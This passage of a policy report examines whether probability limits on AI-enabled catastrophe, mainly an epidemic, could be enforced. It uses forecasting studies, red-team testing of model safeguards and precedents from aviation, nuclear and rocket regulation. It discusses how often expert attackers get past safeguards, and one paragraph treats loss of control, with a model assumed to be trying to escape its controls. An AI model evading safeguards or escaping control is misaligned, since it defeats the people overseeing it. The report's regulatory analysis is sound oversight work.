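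*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies larger commercial models. It estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the bad behaviour. If every prompt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous answer, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 99 per cent chance of finding none, while 500,000 prompts in real use have a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one.

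The method extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in a test. Roughly, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the riskiest prompt's chance of eliciting a dangerous answer by a constant factor. Suppose that chance is one in a million for the riskiest of 100 prompts and one in 10,000 for the riskiest of 1,000. The base-10 logarithm has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third twice more, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts will have a chance of about 1.7 per cent.

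Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000 in tests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of these tests, the method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as were tested, far short of the billions that popular models receive. They also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues say that real attackers may adapt to the model.

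Three papers from 2026 extended these methods. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a single question, and finds that some harmful answers appeared only after 10,000 or more attempts. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* adapts techniques from statistical physics. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* searches for rare events among the numbers inside a model instead of in text, because text is hard to vary in small steps.

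This work could help a regulator check how often a safeguard fails, but that failure rate is very different from the probability of an epidemic. Wu and Hilton note that the behaviour people worry about probably involves long outputs or actions in the outside world, whereas their own study covered single-word outputs. In their misuse tests, Jones and colleagues counted an answer as dangerous if it contained a certain sentence or keyword. Neither study examined whether anyone could use such an answer to carry out an attack.

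### Limits that tests can reach

In the earlier three-step illustration, a model that doubles an attacker's chance of growing a virus adds 0.1 percentage points of risk per attempt. If two attackers a year try to use the model and its safeguards never stop them, the model adds 0.2 points a year. To comply with the example rule, the safeguards have to stop at least half of such attackers. Five trials without a failure would be enough to show this, because safeguards that failed half the time would pass all five only 3 per cent of the time.

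Under the limit of 1 in 100,000 (0.001 percentage points), the safeguards could fail in no more than 0.5 per cent of attempts, and testers would need 600 trials without a failure to show this. Each trial should be a serious attack by a skilled person, lasting perhaps a week. The 600 trials would take 20 testers about seven months, which a large developer could afford.

Testing requires a manageable number of trials because experts estimate the number of attackers and their chances of growing and releasing a virus, so tests don't have to. If 20 attackers a year tried instead of two, testing would require 6,000 trials instead of 600. The result applies only to attackers about as skilled as the testers.

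A regulator could therefore enforce a limit on a measurable step, such as "safeguards fail in fewer than 1 in 100 expert attacks", mostly on test evidence. It couldn't enforce the example rule's limit of 1 in 1,000 that way, because part of the estimate always depends on judgement. That judgement can still be good enough when a model is far from the limit. Neither tests nor a single safety case would show compliance with a limit of one in a million on the catastrophe itself.

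Showing that safeguards don't meet their limit takes much less work. If attackers hired by the regulator succeed in three of their first ten attempts, the safeguards almost certainly don't meet a limit of 1 in 100, since safeguards that did would have at most about a 1 in 9,000 chance of failing at least that often. The regulator could act on that result within weeks.

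## How far expert estimates agree and how well they have held up

Tests can measure how often a model's safeguards fail, but experts still have to judge how many attackers there are and how likely they are to succeed. That judgement is good enough for enforcement if competent experts usually put a model on the same side of the limit. Since 2022 researchers have asked hundreds of people for such probabilities, and enough time has passed to check some of their shorter-term forecasts.

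### Four months of paid argument

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. The 169 participants were either specialists in dangers such as nuclear war, pathogens and AI, or superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. They explained their forecasts in writing, and FRI offered money for persuasive explanations.

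Specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median specialist put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. For extinction from any cause, FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives medians of 6 per cent for specialists and 1 per cent for superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement may reflect different views of how dangerous the world is in general.

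Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because a wrong forecast about 2100 would not embarrass anyone soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

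A regulator's panel might do better. Participants commenting on FRI's announcement complained of slow written exchanges with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one had wanted to hold calls. Another commenter said that 51 per cent of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. A panel that meets in person and pays its members properly would avoid some of these problems, though members with settled views might still not change their minds.

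The organisers could also have got different numbers by recruiting different people or changing the form of the question. About 42 per cent of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI catastrophe is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when FRI asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants. Even a tenfold drop would take an estimate from 0.3 percentage points to 0.03, which would turn a breach of the example rule into compliance.

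Past accuracy might help settle who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' views of long-term risk with their accuracy on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by September 2025. The correlations were all close to zero, and specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. So if a regulator weighted participants by their short-term record, as in Cooke's method, the estimate of long-term risk would change little. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030.

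AI researchers are even further apart. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, but the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Company heads have publicly given figures from 10 to 25 per cent, well inside that range.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the same question, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. A regulator could get much more consistent estimates by polling models, as SaferAI did for most of its cyberattack scenarios, than by polling experts. But Kauk thinks the models probably repeat published polls and other human writing, in which case their agreement adds no evidence about the risk.

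### Medians for the example rule's own event

Extinction by 2100 is much harder to estimate than the event in the example rule. In 2025 FRI published a study that asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about almost exactly that event, for the year 2028.

The median expert put the yearly probability at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Going by the experts' medians, AI with that ability adds 1.2 percentage points, twelve times the example rule's limit.

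The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In a different scenario, where AI enables half of all non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median estimate of 1.25 per cent. The median fell to 0.4 per cent if developers kept their models' weights private and protected them against jailbreaks, and if major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. This is 0.1 percentage points above the starting figure, exactly the increase the example rule allows.

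It would be rash to approve a model on that basis. If the medians are rounded to one decimal place, the true difference could be anything from almost nothing to 0.2 percentage points. The DNA screening is also outside the developer's control, so whether the same model complies could depend on whether the law requires screening. And the experts' 0.3 per cent forecast for 2028 is unconditional, so it already includes whatever help they expected AI to give attackers by then. The increase would be larger if measured against a world without AI.

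Subtracting one median from another can also give the wrong verdict. Suppose three experts put the probability of catastrophe at 0.01, 0.3 and 1 per cent without a model, and at 0.45, 0.32 and 1.05 per cent with it. The median rises from 0.3 to 0.45 per cent, so the model appears to add 0.15 percentage points and fail. But the second and third experts think it adds only 0.02 and 0.05 points, so two of the three would pass it. A regulator should ask each expert directly how much the model adds.

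GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reached a result of similar size using a model based on past cases and expert judgement, rather than experts' overall impressions. The model puts the yearly probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker at 0.15 per cent, rising to 1.0 per cent with AI help. That increase of 0.85 percentage points is also well over the limit. Reviewers gave similar medians but were highly uncertain.

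### The spread behind the medians

Individual forecasters disagreed much more than these medians suggest. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median was again 0.3 per cent. A quarter of the forecasters said 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter said 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference.

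This disagreement about the starting probability can decide a case even when forecasters agree on how much a model multiplies it. The table assumes they all accept the same multiplier and shows how many percentage points the model then adds.

| Effect of the model on the probability | Forecaster who starts at 0.005% | Forecaster who starts at 0.3% | Forecaster who starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
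| 1.1 times | 0.0005, passes | 0.03, passes | 0.1, just passes |
| 2 times | 0.005, passes | 0.3, fails | 1, fails |
| 5 times | 0.02, passes | 1.2, fails | 4, fails |
| 25 times | 0.12, fails | 7.2, fails | 24, fails |

The three agree only if the model raises the probability by no more than a tenth or multiplies it by more than 21. The median expert associated the virology test with a fivefold rise, which is between those limits, so the three disagree.

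If the regulator goes by the panel's median, its verdict will depend on who is on the panel. Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the forecasters again after the results of a laboratory trial came in. The median was 0.2 per cent for the whole group and 0.1 per cent for the 15 who had predicted the trial best. A model that multiplies the probability by 1.6 adds 0.12 percentage points to the whole group's figure and fails, but adds 0.06 points to the smaller group's figure and passes.

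One solution is for the government to set the starting probability for all developers, as it could do for the number of attackers. Another is a relative limit, for example that no model may raise the probability by more than a third. Forecasters who agreed about a model's proportional effect would then reach the same verdict, whatever their starting probability. But nobody would know how much danger the law allowed. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people, a rise of a third would add about 2 expected deaths a year from a starting probability of 0.005 per cent, and about 330 from 1 per cent.

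### Eighteen risks above 10 per cent

The MIT-led survey mentioned earlier, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covered a wider range of risks. It used the Delphi method with 272 experts from 37 countries, in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each of the 24 risks.

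When the panel assumed practical, cost-effective safeguards, the number of risks it gave at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fell from 18 to five, though no risk fell below 5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues write that a 10 per cent chance over five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks.

If a law capped each risk at that level, dangerous AI capabilities would clearly exceed the cap under business as usual, since the panel's average was 21.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4. For false information the average was 12.8 per cent and the interval ran from 8.9 to 18.1, so a slightly different panel might have put it under the cap. These intervals describe only the average, and individual experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. A few very high answers can also raise an average considerably,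 as the gap between 5 and 16.2 per cent in the survey of AI researchers shows.

The survey's broad definition of catastrophe also had a large effect. The researchers first set the financial bar at 10 billion dollars, but raised it to 100 billion after a pilot because some risks were already causing more than 10 billion dollars of damage a year. An expert could perhaps still reach 100 billion by adding up five years of ordinary AI-assisted fraud, without any single disaster. Forecasting tournaments that required about 800 million deaths, instead of a million, produced probabilities of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. Saeri and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the stricter definition, but it is hard to say how much of the difference it explains.

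The separate figures also can't be combined into a total. For 18 risks that each have a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 85 per cent if the risks are independent and 10 per cent if the catastrophes always happen together. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how the risks are related, but they warn that the risks are probably correlated. A regulator with a limit on total risk would have to ask experts to estimate the total directly.

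### Forecasts that events overtook

People who forecast AI progress in 2022 mostly expected too little of it. Four of the tournament questions that have resolved concerned AI test results, three on standard benchmarks and one on winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists 24.6 per cent. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3 per cent likely and the specialists 8.6 per cent.

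The 2025 biological study had the same problem within months. Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025.

Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. The median forecaster expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the group with models to complete all three core tasks. In fact, 6.6 per cent of the internet group and 5.2 per cent of the group with models did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Virologists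 overestimated the most, expecting 40 per cent of the group with models to succeed, while superforecasters expected 16 per cent, although Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between the groups of forecasters are noisy.

Models reached the test scores much earlier than expected, but they helped novices in the laboratory trial much less than expected, so a regulator can't correct for these errors by assuming that danger arrives sooner than experts predict. The specialists' forecasts were better than the superforecasters' on AI benchmarks and worse on the laboratory trial, so neither group is clearly the better one to rely on. The median of the tournament forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is a reason to use panels, but it was no more accurate than extending the current trend.

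Experts were also slow to raise their estimates in line with earlier forecasts. In the first biological study, the median expert said the yearly probability would be 1.5 per cent if AI matched the top virologists on the test. AI had done so by the time Parry and colleagues ran their first survey, but the median in that survey was still 0.3 per cent. The panels were different, some forecasters may not have known about the result, and experts may have imagined that a model with such a score would have other abilities too. Even so, a regulator that had written the 1.5 per cent estimate into its rules would have banned models that the second panel might have allowed.

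These misses matter for how often a regulator should revise its estimates. A review every five years would have come too late for the virology test, and an annual review might have too. It would be safer to set a rule in advance that a new test result or trial triggers an immediate review. Experts can also estimate in advance how much the risk would rise under several possible results. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models in which 25 per cent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of the internet group. Their median estimate of the probability of an outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3 per cent.

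Such conversions also need checking against later evidence. The one real trial moved the median from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, a shift of 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the whole increase that the example rule allows a model to cause. A regulator that kept the old starting figure could reject a model that it would approve using the new one.

### Agreement on one side of the limit

Experts who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree on whether it exceeds a limit, depending on where the limit is set. For extinction, they agree when the limit is very strict. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent by 2100 comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year if the risk is spread evenly. Russell's loosest figure for an acceptable risk of extinction was one in 100 million. If he meant that as a yearly limit, even the superforecasters, the more optimistic group, put the risk at about 5,000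 times the limit. A limit of 1 per cent by 2100 would have put the two groups on opposite sides. These estimates cover the total risk from AI, so they would not show which developer had to stop.

The same thing happens with the epidemic. With a limit of 0.0001 points, all three forecasters in the table would fail even the model that raises the probability by a tenth. With a limit of 5 points, all three would pass the model that multiplies the probability by five, but the law would allow at least 5,000 expected deaths a year from a single model. A legislature could get agreement by moving the limit in either direction, but it would be choosing the limit to suit the assessors instead of deciding how much danger to accept. At 0.1 points, experts can probably agree about models with no useful skill in virology, but they will often disagree about models that do well on virology tests, which are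 the ones a regulator most needs to judge.

A regulator could build this into the rule by treating a verdict as settled if nine in ten panel members put the model on the same side of the threshold, and otherwise leaving the case to whoever bears the burden of proof. The first set of forecasts would not settle the verdict on the model that multiplies the probability by five, since at least a quarter of the forecasters would have passed that model and at least half would have failed it.

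Evidence seems more likely than argument to bring the panel closer to nine in ten. The tournament's participants hardly changed their forecasts in four months of debate, but the forecasters in the biological survey gave notably narrower ranges after seeing the trial results. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so some of the narrowing may be conformity. A regulator could find out how much by showing half of a panel the next trial's results and the other half only their fellow members' forecasts.

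## Whether the practice of other regulators carries over to AI

Governments regulate new reactor designs and new rockets, often with numerical limits, although nobody can observe how often the reactors melt down or know in advance how often the rockets will explode. Supporters of probability thresholds for AI therefore look to this regulation as a model. Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank. In all four industries, governments decide how much risk is acceptable and how companies must measure it. Companies then have to show that they comply, and inspectors keep checking after approval.

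In late 2024, when Behrens and Özcan wrote, AI developers instead chose their own limits and tests, and government institutes examined a model only if its developer let them. The same danger could therefore lead to different decisions. If a model could help a science student make a pathogen, Anthropic's policy at the time required Anthropic to stop development, while OpenAI's policy only required OpenAI to hold back the release.

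A law could reverse this arrangement. Whether it could also make up for the lack of a measured probability depends on how regulators in the other industries deal with quantities they can't measure either.

### Aviation: a number for hardware and a procedure for software

In the United States, a failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this limit from past accident rates. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they limited accidents caused by all systems together to one per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

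Manufacturers show compliance mostly by calculation. If an aircraft becomes uncontrollable only when three hydraulic systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance is one in a trillion per hour, provided the failures are independent. The failure rates come from tests and long service records. Designers must also make sure that no single failure, however unlikely, would be catastrophic, which gives some protection if the calculation is wrong.

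The calculation contains no failure rate for software, because testing can't demonstrate one that low. Manufacturers grade each program by what would happen if it failed, from level A for a catastrophe to level E for no effect on safety. The level determines how strictly engineers must develop and check the program. At level A, they must trace the code to written requirements and test that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Meeting these requirements doesn't let the manufacturer claim any particular failure rate.

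The grading resembles a capability threshold, since the possible harm triggers precautions without anyone stating a probability. It depends on someone judging the harm correctly. For the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in software that could push the aircraft's nose down. It rated the fault as less than catastrophic and let the software rely on a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing misjudged how people would behave, which is also the most uncertain part of most risk estimates for AI.

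An AI regulator could copy aviation's grading, but it would need different precautions. Aviation's procedure depends on engineers having written the program to meet a list of requirements, but developers train a language model on data and can't trace its weights to a requirement.

### American nuclear power: numbers for judging the rules

Behrens and Özcan write that American operators must show that each reactor's chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 a year. The figure exists, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it as less binding than that.

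In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals on the principle that nuclear power should not add significantly to the other risks people face. It expressed the goals as two "quantitative health objectives" for people living near a plant. Their yearly risk of early death from a reactor accident should be at most about 5 in 10 million, and their yearly risk of fatal cancer from the plant at most about 2 in a million. Each figure is about a thousandth of the corresponding risk people already face from other accidents or cancers. The 1 in 10,000 limit on core damage is a conservative proxy that engineers use to show that water-cooled reactors meet these objectives.

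NRC's *Alternative Approaches Considered for Selected Topics* recounts that in 1990 the commissioners told their staff to use the goals "in a more generic sense and not to make specific licensing decisions". A plant gets its licence by complying with detailed rules on matters such as cooling, power supplies and emergency planning. The NRC presumes that a plant that follows all the rules is adequately safe, and it has repeatedly declined to define "adequate" more precisely. Since the late 1990s it has given risk estimates more weight in individual decisions, such as whether to let an operator change a plant, but only as one consideration among several.

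Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors, reopened the question. The existing rules reflect decades of experience with water-cooled reactors, so the NRC's staff drafted more general requirements to suit other designs. They wanted to make the health objectives binding as one of several safety criteria, because without the detailed rules nothing else would guarantee the same overall level of safety. This argument has some force for AI, which also lacks detailed rules built up over decades.

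Opponents of using quantitative health objectives to judge a nuclear plant's performance made much the same objection that critics make to probability thresholds for AI. Stein (2022), in *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation*, opposed this use of the objectives. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53* argued that nobody could comply because the effects were too small to measure in real time. If 10,000 people live near a plant that is exactly at the limit for early deaths, accidents would kill one of them every 200 years on average.

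Commissioner Annie Caputo had other reasons. She explained in *Summary of Commissioner Caputo's Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021* that the goals were never meant for individual plants. She also thought that a limit based only on risk conflicted with the NRC's legal duty to consider costs whenever a rule goes beyond adequate protection.

The Commission rejected the binding objectives in March 2024. In *Staff Requirements* (NRC, 2024), it told the staff to have each applicant propose its own measure of total risk and a method for calculating it. The staff were also to look for ways to stop applicants from changing either without permission. Operators would not have to show continuously that they met the measure, and the NRC's approval of the measure would not by itself mean that the plant was safe enough.

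The NRC published its final Part 53 rule on 30 March 2026 as an optional route to a licence, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires risk measures that satisfy objectives "acceptable to" the NRC, without giving a number. Applicants still have to calculate these measures, and K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that probabilistic risk assessment is more central to Part 53 than to the older rules.

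Several commenters on the draft complained that the requirement was too vague. One wanted a figure for acceptable risk, and another thought it unrealistic to expect an applicant to invent a measure, since the existing ones had taken years to develop (NRC 2026). The NRC replied that applicants could still use the health objectives and that no single requirement decides whether a plant is safe enough. The Breakthrough Institute had welcomed the removal of the objectives, but in its *Part 53* it complained that the final rule doesn't clearly define "safe enough".

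Critics of probability thresholds can fairly cite this episode, because the NRC, with half a century of experience and an established method of risk assessment, considered a binding number and decided against it. But it still requires risk estimates, reviews the method behind them and weighs them with other evidence, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI. In 2026 it also proposed guidance that would add numbers at a lower level, with "determinate and data-backed thresholds" for sorting possible accidents into categories.

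### British nuclear power: a band between two limits

British regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. The operator makes its argument in a safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation judges each case individually and can withhold or revoke the licence.

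With a wide band, uncertainty about the probability is less likely to change the outcome of a case. An operator whose estimate runs from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 500,000 has the same duty at both ends. Suppose an AI law set an upper limit of 1 percentage point for the example rule's event and a lower limit of 0.001 points. The earlier estimate of 0.015 to 0.67 points would fall entirely between them, so the regulator could stop arguing about the probability and ask whether the developer had taken every reasonable precaution. As with Hand's rule, a rough estimate is often enough to answer that question. The British test is stricter than Hand's rule because it also requires precautions that cost somewhat more than they are worth.

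The disadvantage is that a developer who had run out of reasonable precautions could release a model that adds almost a full point, or about 1,000 expected deaths a year. The approach also relies on inspectors knowing what good practice looks like. Nuclear inspectors can compare a plant with many others that have run safely for decades, but AI has much less established practice, and a precaution that worked on last year's models may not work on this year's.

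### Regulators that prescribe the calculation

Some regulators deal with missing data by telling companies what to assume. The United States limits the expected casualties from a commercial rocket launch, currently to 1 in 10,000 per launch for all dangers combined. Applying the limit requires an estimate of how likely the rocket is to fail. A new rocket has little or no flight record, so if it has flown fewer than twice, federal rules require the estimate to take account of earlier flights by vehicles that companies developed and launched in similar circumstances. A new company's first rocket is therefore judged largely by the first rockets of other new companies, many of which failed, and its own record counts later.

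Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody can say which past cases are a fair comparison for an AI catastrophe. The launch rules specify which past cases to use for rockets, and the government can defend that choice because rockets fail often enough to test it. An AI regulator could compare a new model with earlier releases, but none of those has caused a catastrophe, so the comparison would provide little evidence of how likely the new model is to cause one.

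A launch company can also comply under a pessimistic assumption by limiting the harm a failure would cause. If it must assume that its rocket has a 50 per cent chance of failing, it complies as long as a failure would cause no more than 0.0002 casualties on average. If it must assume that the rocket will fail, the limit is 0.0001. Launching over open sea can keep casualties below either limit. An AI developer can similarly limit harm by restricting access to its model, but such safeguards are less reliable than launching over open sea, and a developer that publishes the weights can no longer restrict access.

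Dutch rules on hazardous industrial sites go furthest. They limit the yearly risk of death at nearby homes to 1 in a million. European comparison exercises showed that analysts who chose their own models and data could get widely different results for the same plant. The Dutch government now prescribes a program, Safeti-NL, and a manual of standard assumptions, such as how often a storage tank bursts. Two consultants who assess the same site should therefore get nearly the same estimate. It may still be wrong, since the standard frequencies can't reflect everything about a particular tank, but neither consultant can lower it by choosing a more convenient model.

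Chemical regulators use default safety factors. Suppose the highest dose of a pesticide that doesn't harm rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Regulators typically divide by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, which leaves 0.5 milligrams. For pesticides in food, American law has since 1996 added a further factor of 10 to protect children, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. This lowers the limit to 0.05 milligrams. The manufacturer loses nine tenths of the allowance because it lacks the data, even if nobody has shown it to be wrong, so it has a reason to collect them.

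In all these cases the government sets the method as well as the number. An inspector can then check whether the company followed the method, without proving that the resulting probability is correct. Airliner certification combines a calculated figure for hardware with a prescribed procedure for software. Part 53 instead left the measure and the method to the applicant, which led to many of the complaints about uncertainty.

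Drug regulation is a precedent for the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks. Companies must run trials to show that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms, and regulators revise that judgment as reports of side effects come in. But a trial measures benefits and harms in the same patients, so the people who take the risk also stand to gain. People who never use an AI model would bear much of the risk of an AI-enabled epidemic, and no trial can measure that risk.

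### Other industries' numbers would not suit an epidemic

If a legislature copied a risk limit from another industry, the probability it allowed would depend almost entirely on which limit it copied. The table converts several limits into the highest yearly probability each would allow for the event in the example rule, assuming that the epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people and that the risk is spread evenly over eight billion.

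| Limit | Epidemics it would allow |
|---|---|
| British nuclear, 1 in 10,000 per person | 8 a year |
| British nuclear, 1 in a million per person | 8 in 100 years |
| American nuclear goal for early deaths, 5 in 10 million per person | 4 in 100 years |
| The example rule | 1 in 1,000 years |
| British nuclear target for accidents that kill 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 years |
| American rocket launches | 1 in a billion launches |
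| Dutch guide value for groups near hazardous sites | 1 in 10 trillion years |

Limits on individual risk are far too loose for AI catastrophe because they are meant to protect people who live next to a plant. Koessler and colleagues note that some American oil and gas facilities face stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. The risk from an epidemic isn't concentrated around one site, so an epidemic could kill 100,000 people while each person's risk stayed tiny.

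The Dutch guide value has the opposite problem. Like the Dutch nuclear limits, it gets a hundred times stricter for every tenfold rise in deaths. This works for a tank that might kill 10 or 100 people, but at 100,000 deaths it requires a probability so low that no argument could demonstrate it, given how often arguments contain mistakes. A legislature therefore has to choose its own number for AI.

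### What other regulators have that an AI regulator lacks

Risk calculations for aircraft and reactors start from the known failure rates of their parts, but a language model has no parts with known failure rates. The nearest equivalent is a safeguard whose failure rate testers can measure, but that rate covers only one step on the way to a catastrophe.

Prescribed assumptions also work best when designs change slowly. Even in nuclear power, a new design can make a proxy useless. The NRC acknowledges that "core damage" may have no clear meaning for a reactor whose fuel is molten in normal operation, so the usual limit on it can't be applied there. A virology test could fail in the same way if a later model helped attackers by operating laboratory equipment instead of answering questions. Reactor designs stay in use for decades, but AI developers replace their best models within months, so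 a manual of standard AI assumptions could be out of date soon after publication.

Evidence from physics and biology supports the methods used in other industries. Experiments show how a cloud of chlorine spreads, and comparisons between species give some support to the factor of 10 used to extrapolate from rats to people. No comparable evidence shows whether the right allowance for an AI model that nobody has tested properly is 3 or 300. An AI regulator could still pick 10, and the rule would be just as enforceable, but much harder to defend as a measure of safety.

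The other industries also mostly leave deliberate attackers out of their probabilities. The one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft covers equipment failures, not hijackings, and the tank frequencies in the Dutch manual cover accidents. The main concern with the example rule's epidemic is a deliberate attack, so a regulator could not rely on these methods alone.

### Specifying the attacker instead of estimating the risk

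Nuclear regulators deal with attackers separately. Part 53 doesn't require operators to design plants against attacks by enemies of the United States, and the NRC covers other malicious acts under its security rules. These rules describe a "design-basis threat", a hypothetical group of attackers with specified numbers, skills and weapons. A plant's guards must be able to defeat this group, and nobody has to estimate how often real attackers will come. The details of the threat are secret. The NRC made it more demanding after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and has tested guards with mock assaults.

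This seems the most useful precedent for AI misuse. A government could specify a reference attacker, such as three biology graduates with a year, a modest budget and several stolen accounts, and require developers to show that hired testers with similar skills can't get useful help from the model. Intelligence services could help write the specification without showing companies their files. All developers would be tested against the same attacker, so a company could no longer pass by assuming that fewer groups will attempt an attack.

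A regulator that wanted to keep the 0.1 points could combine the reference attacker with the other borrowed devices. Suppose it fixes two attempts a year, both using the model, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without it. It also sets a default, modelled on the chemical factors, that a model raises the chance of success tenfold unless a good study shows otherwise. Without safeguards, the model would then add:

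*2 × (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.8 percentage points a year*

To keep the added risk below 0.1 points, the model's safeguards may fail in no more than about 5.6 per cent of attempts, which testers can show with 53 serious attacks and no failures. If the developer pays for a study that convincingly shows the model only doubles the chance of success, the model adds 0.2 points without safeguards. The safeguards may then fail half the time, and five serious attacks with no failures are enough to show that they meet this limit. The verdict depends on tests that an inspector can repeat. A developer that has done no study needs stricter safeguards.

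The method would enforce the rule as written only as far as its assumptions hold. If 20 groups a year attempted an attack instead of the assumed two, models at the limit would each add ten times as much risk as the law allows. A mistake in a prescribed method also affects every model at once, rather than only the models of one developer whose assessors got something wrong, and developers have no reason to look for errors that make their models look safe. They would also learn to defend against the reference attacker, and might neglect real attackers who work differently.

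Loss of control is a harder case because the model is the adversary. A regulator could require developers to assume that the model is trying to escape and to show that their controls would still stop it. But models become more skilled with every release, so a fixed specification of the attacker's skill would soon be too weak. Updating the specification for each model would require testers who can play an attacker as skilled as that model.

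Any of this would be hard to keep up to date. Congress passed the law behind Part 53 in 2019, and the NRC published the final rule in 2026. Behrens and Özcan point out that risk rules often came only after disasters. For example, the United States introduced safety procedures for federal dams in 1978, after several dams had failed. An AI regulator would have to write its method before any catastrophe had shown whether it worked.

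An AI regulator could save time by putting the method in guidance instead of in the law. The NRC's guidance describes methods it will accept, and applicants who follow them get through the process more easily, but they may propose others. An AI regulator could likewise publish its reference attacker and default factors as guidance and revise them every few months, while the 0.1 stayed in the statute. A developer with better evidence could then argue for a different method, although each such case would bring back the dispute between experts that the prescribed method was meant to avoid.

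## Whether a court would uphold a decision based on an estimate

A developer that loses a valuable product because of an estimate will probably sue. In most American cases against a regulator, judges check the regulator's work rather than make their own estimates, and they check some parts much more strictly than others.

### What American judges check

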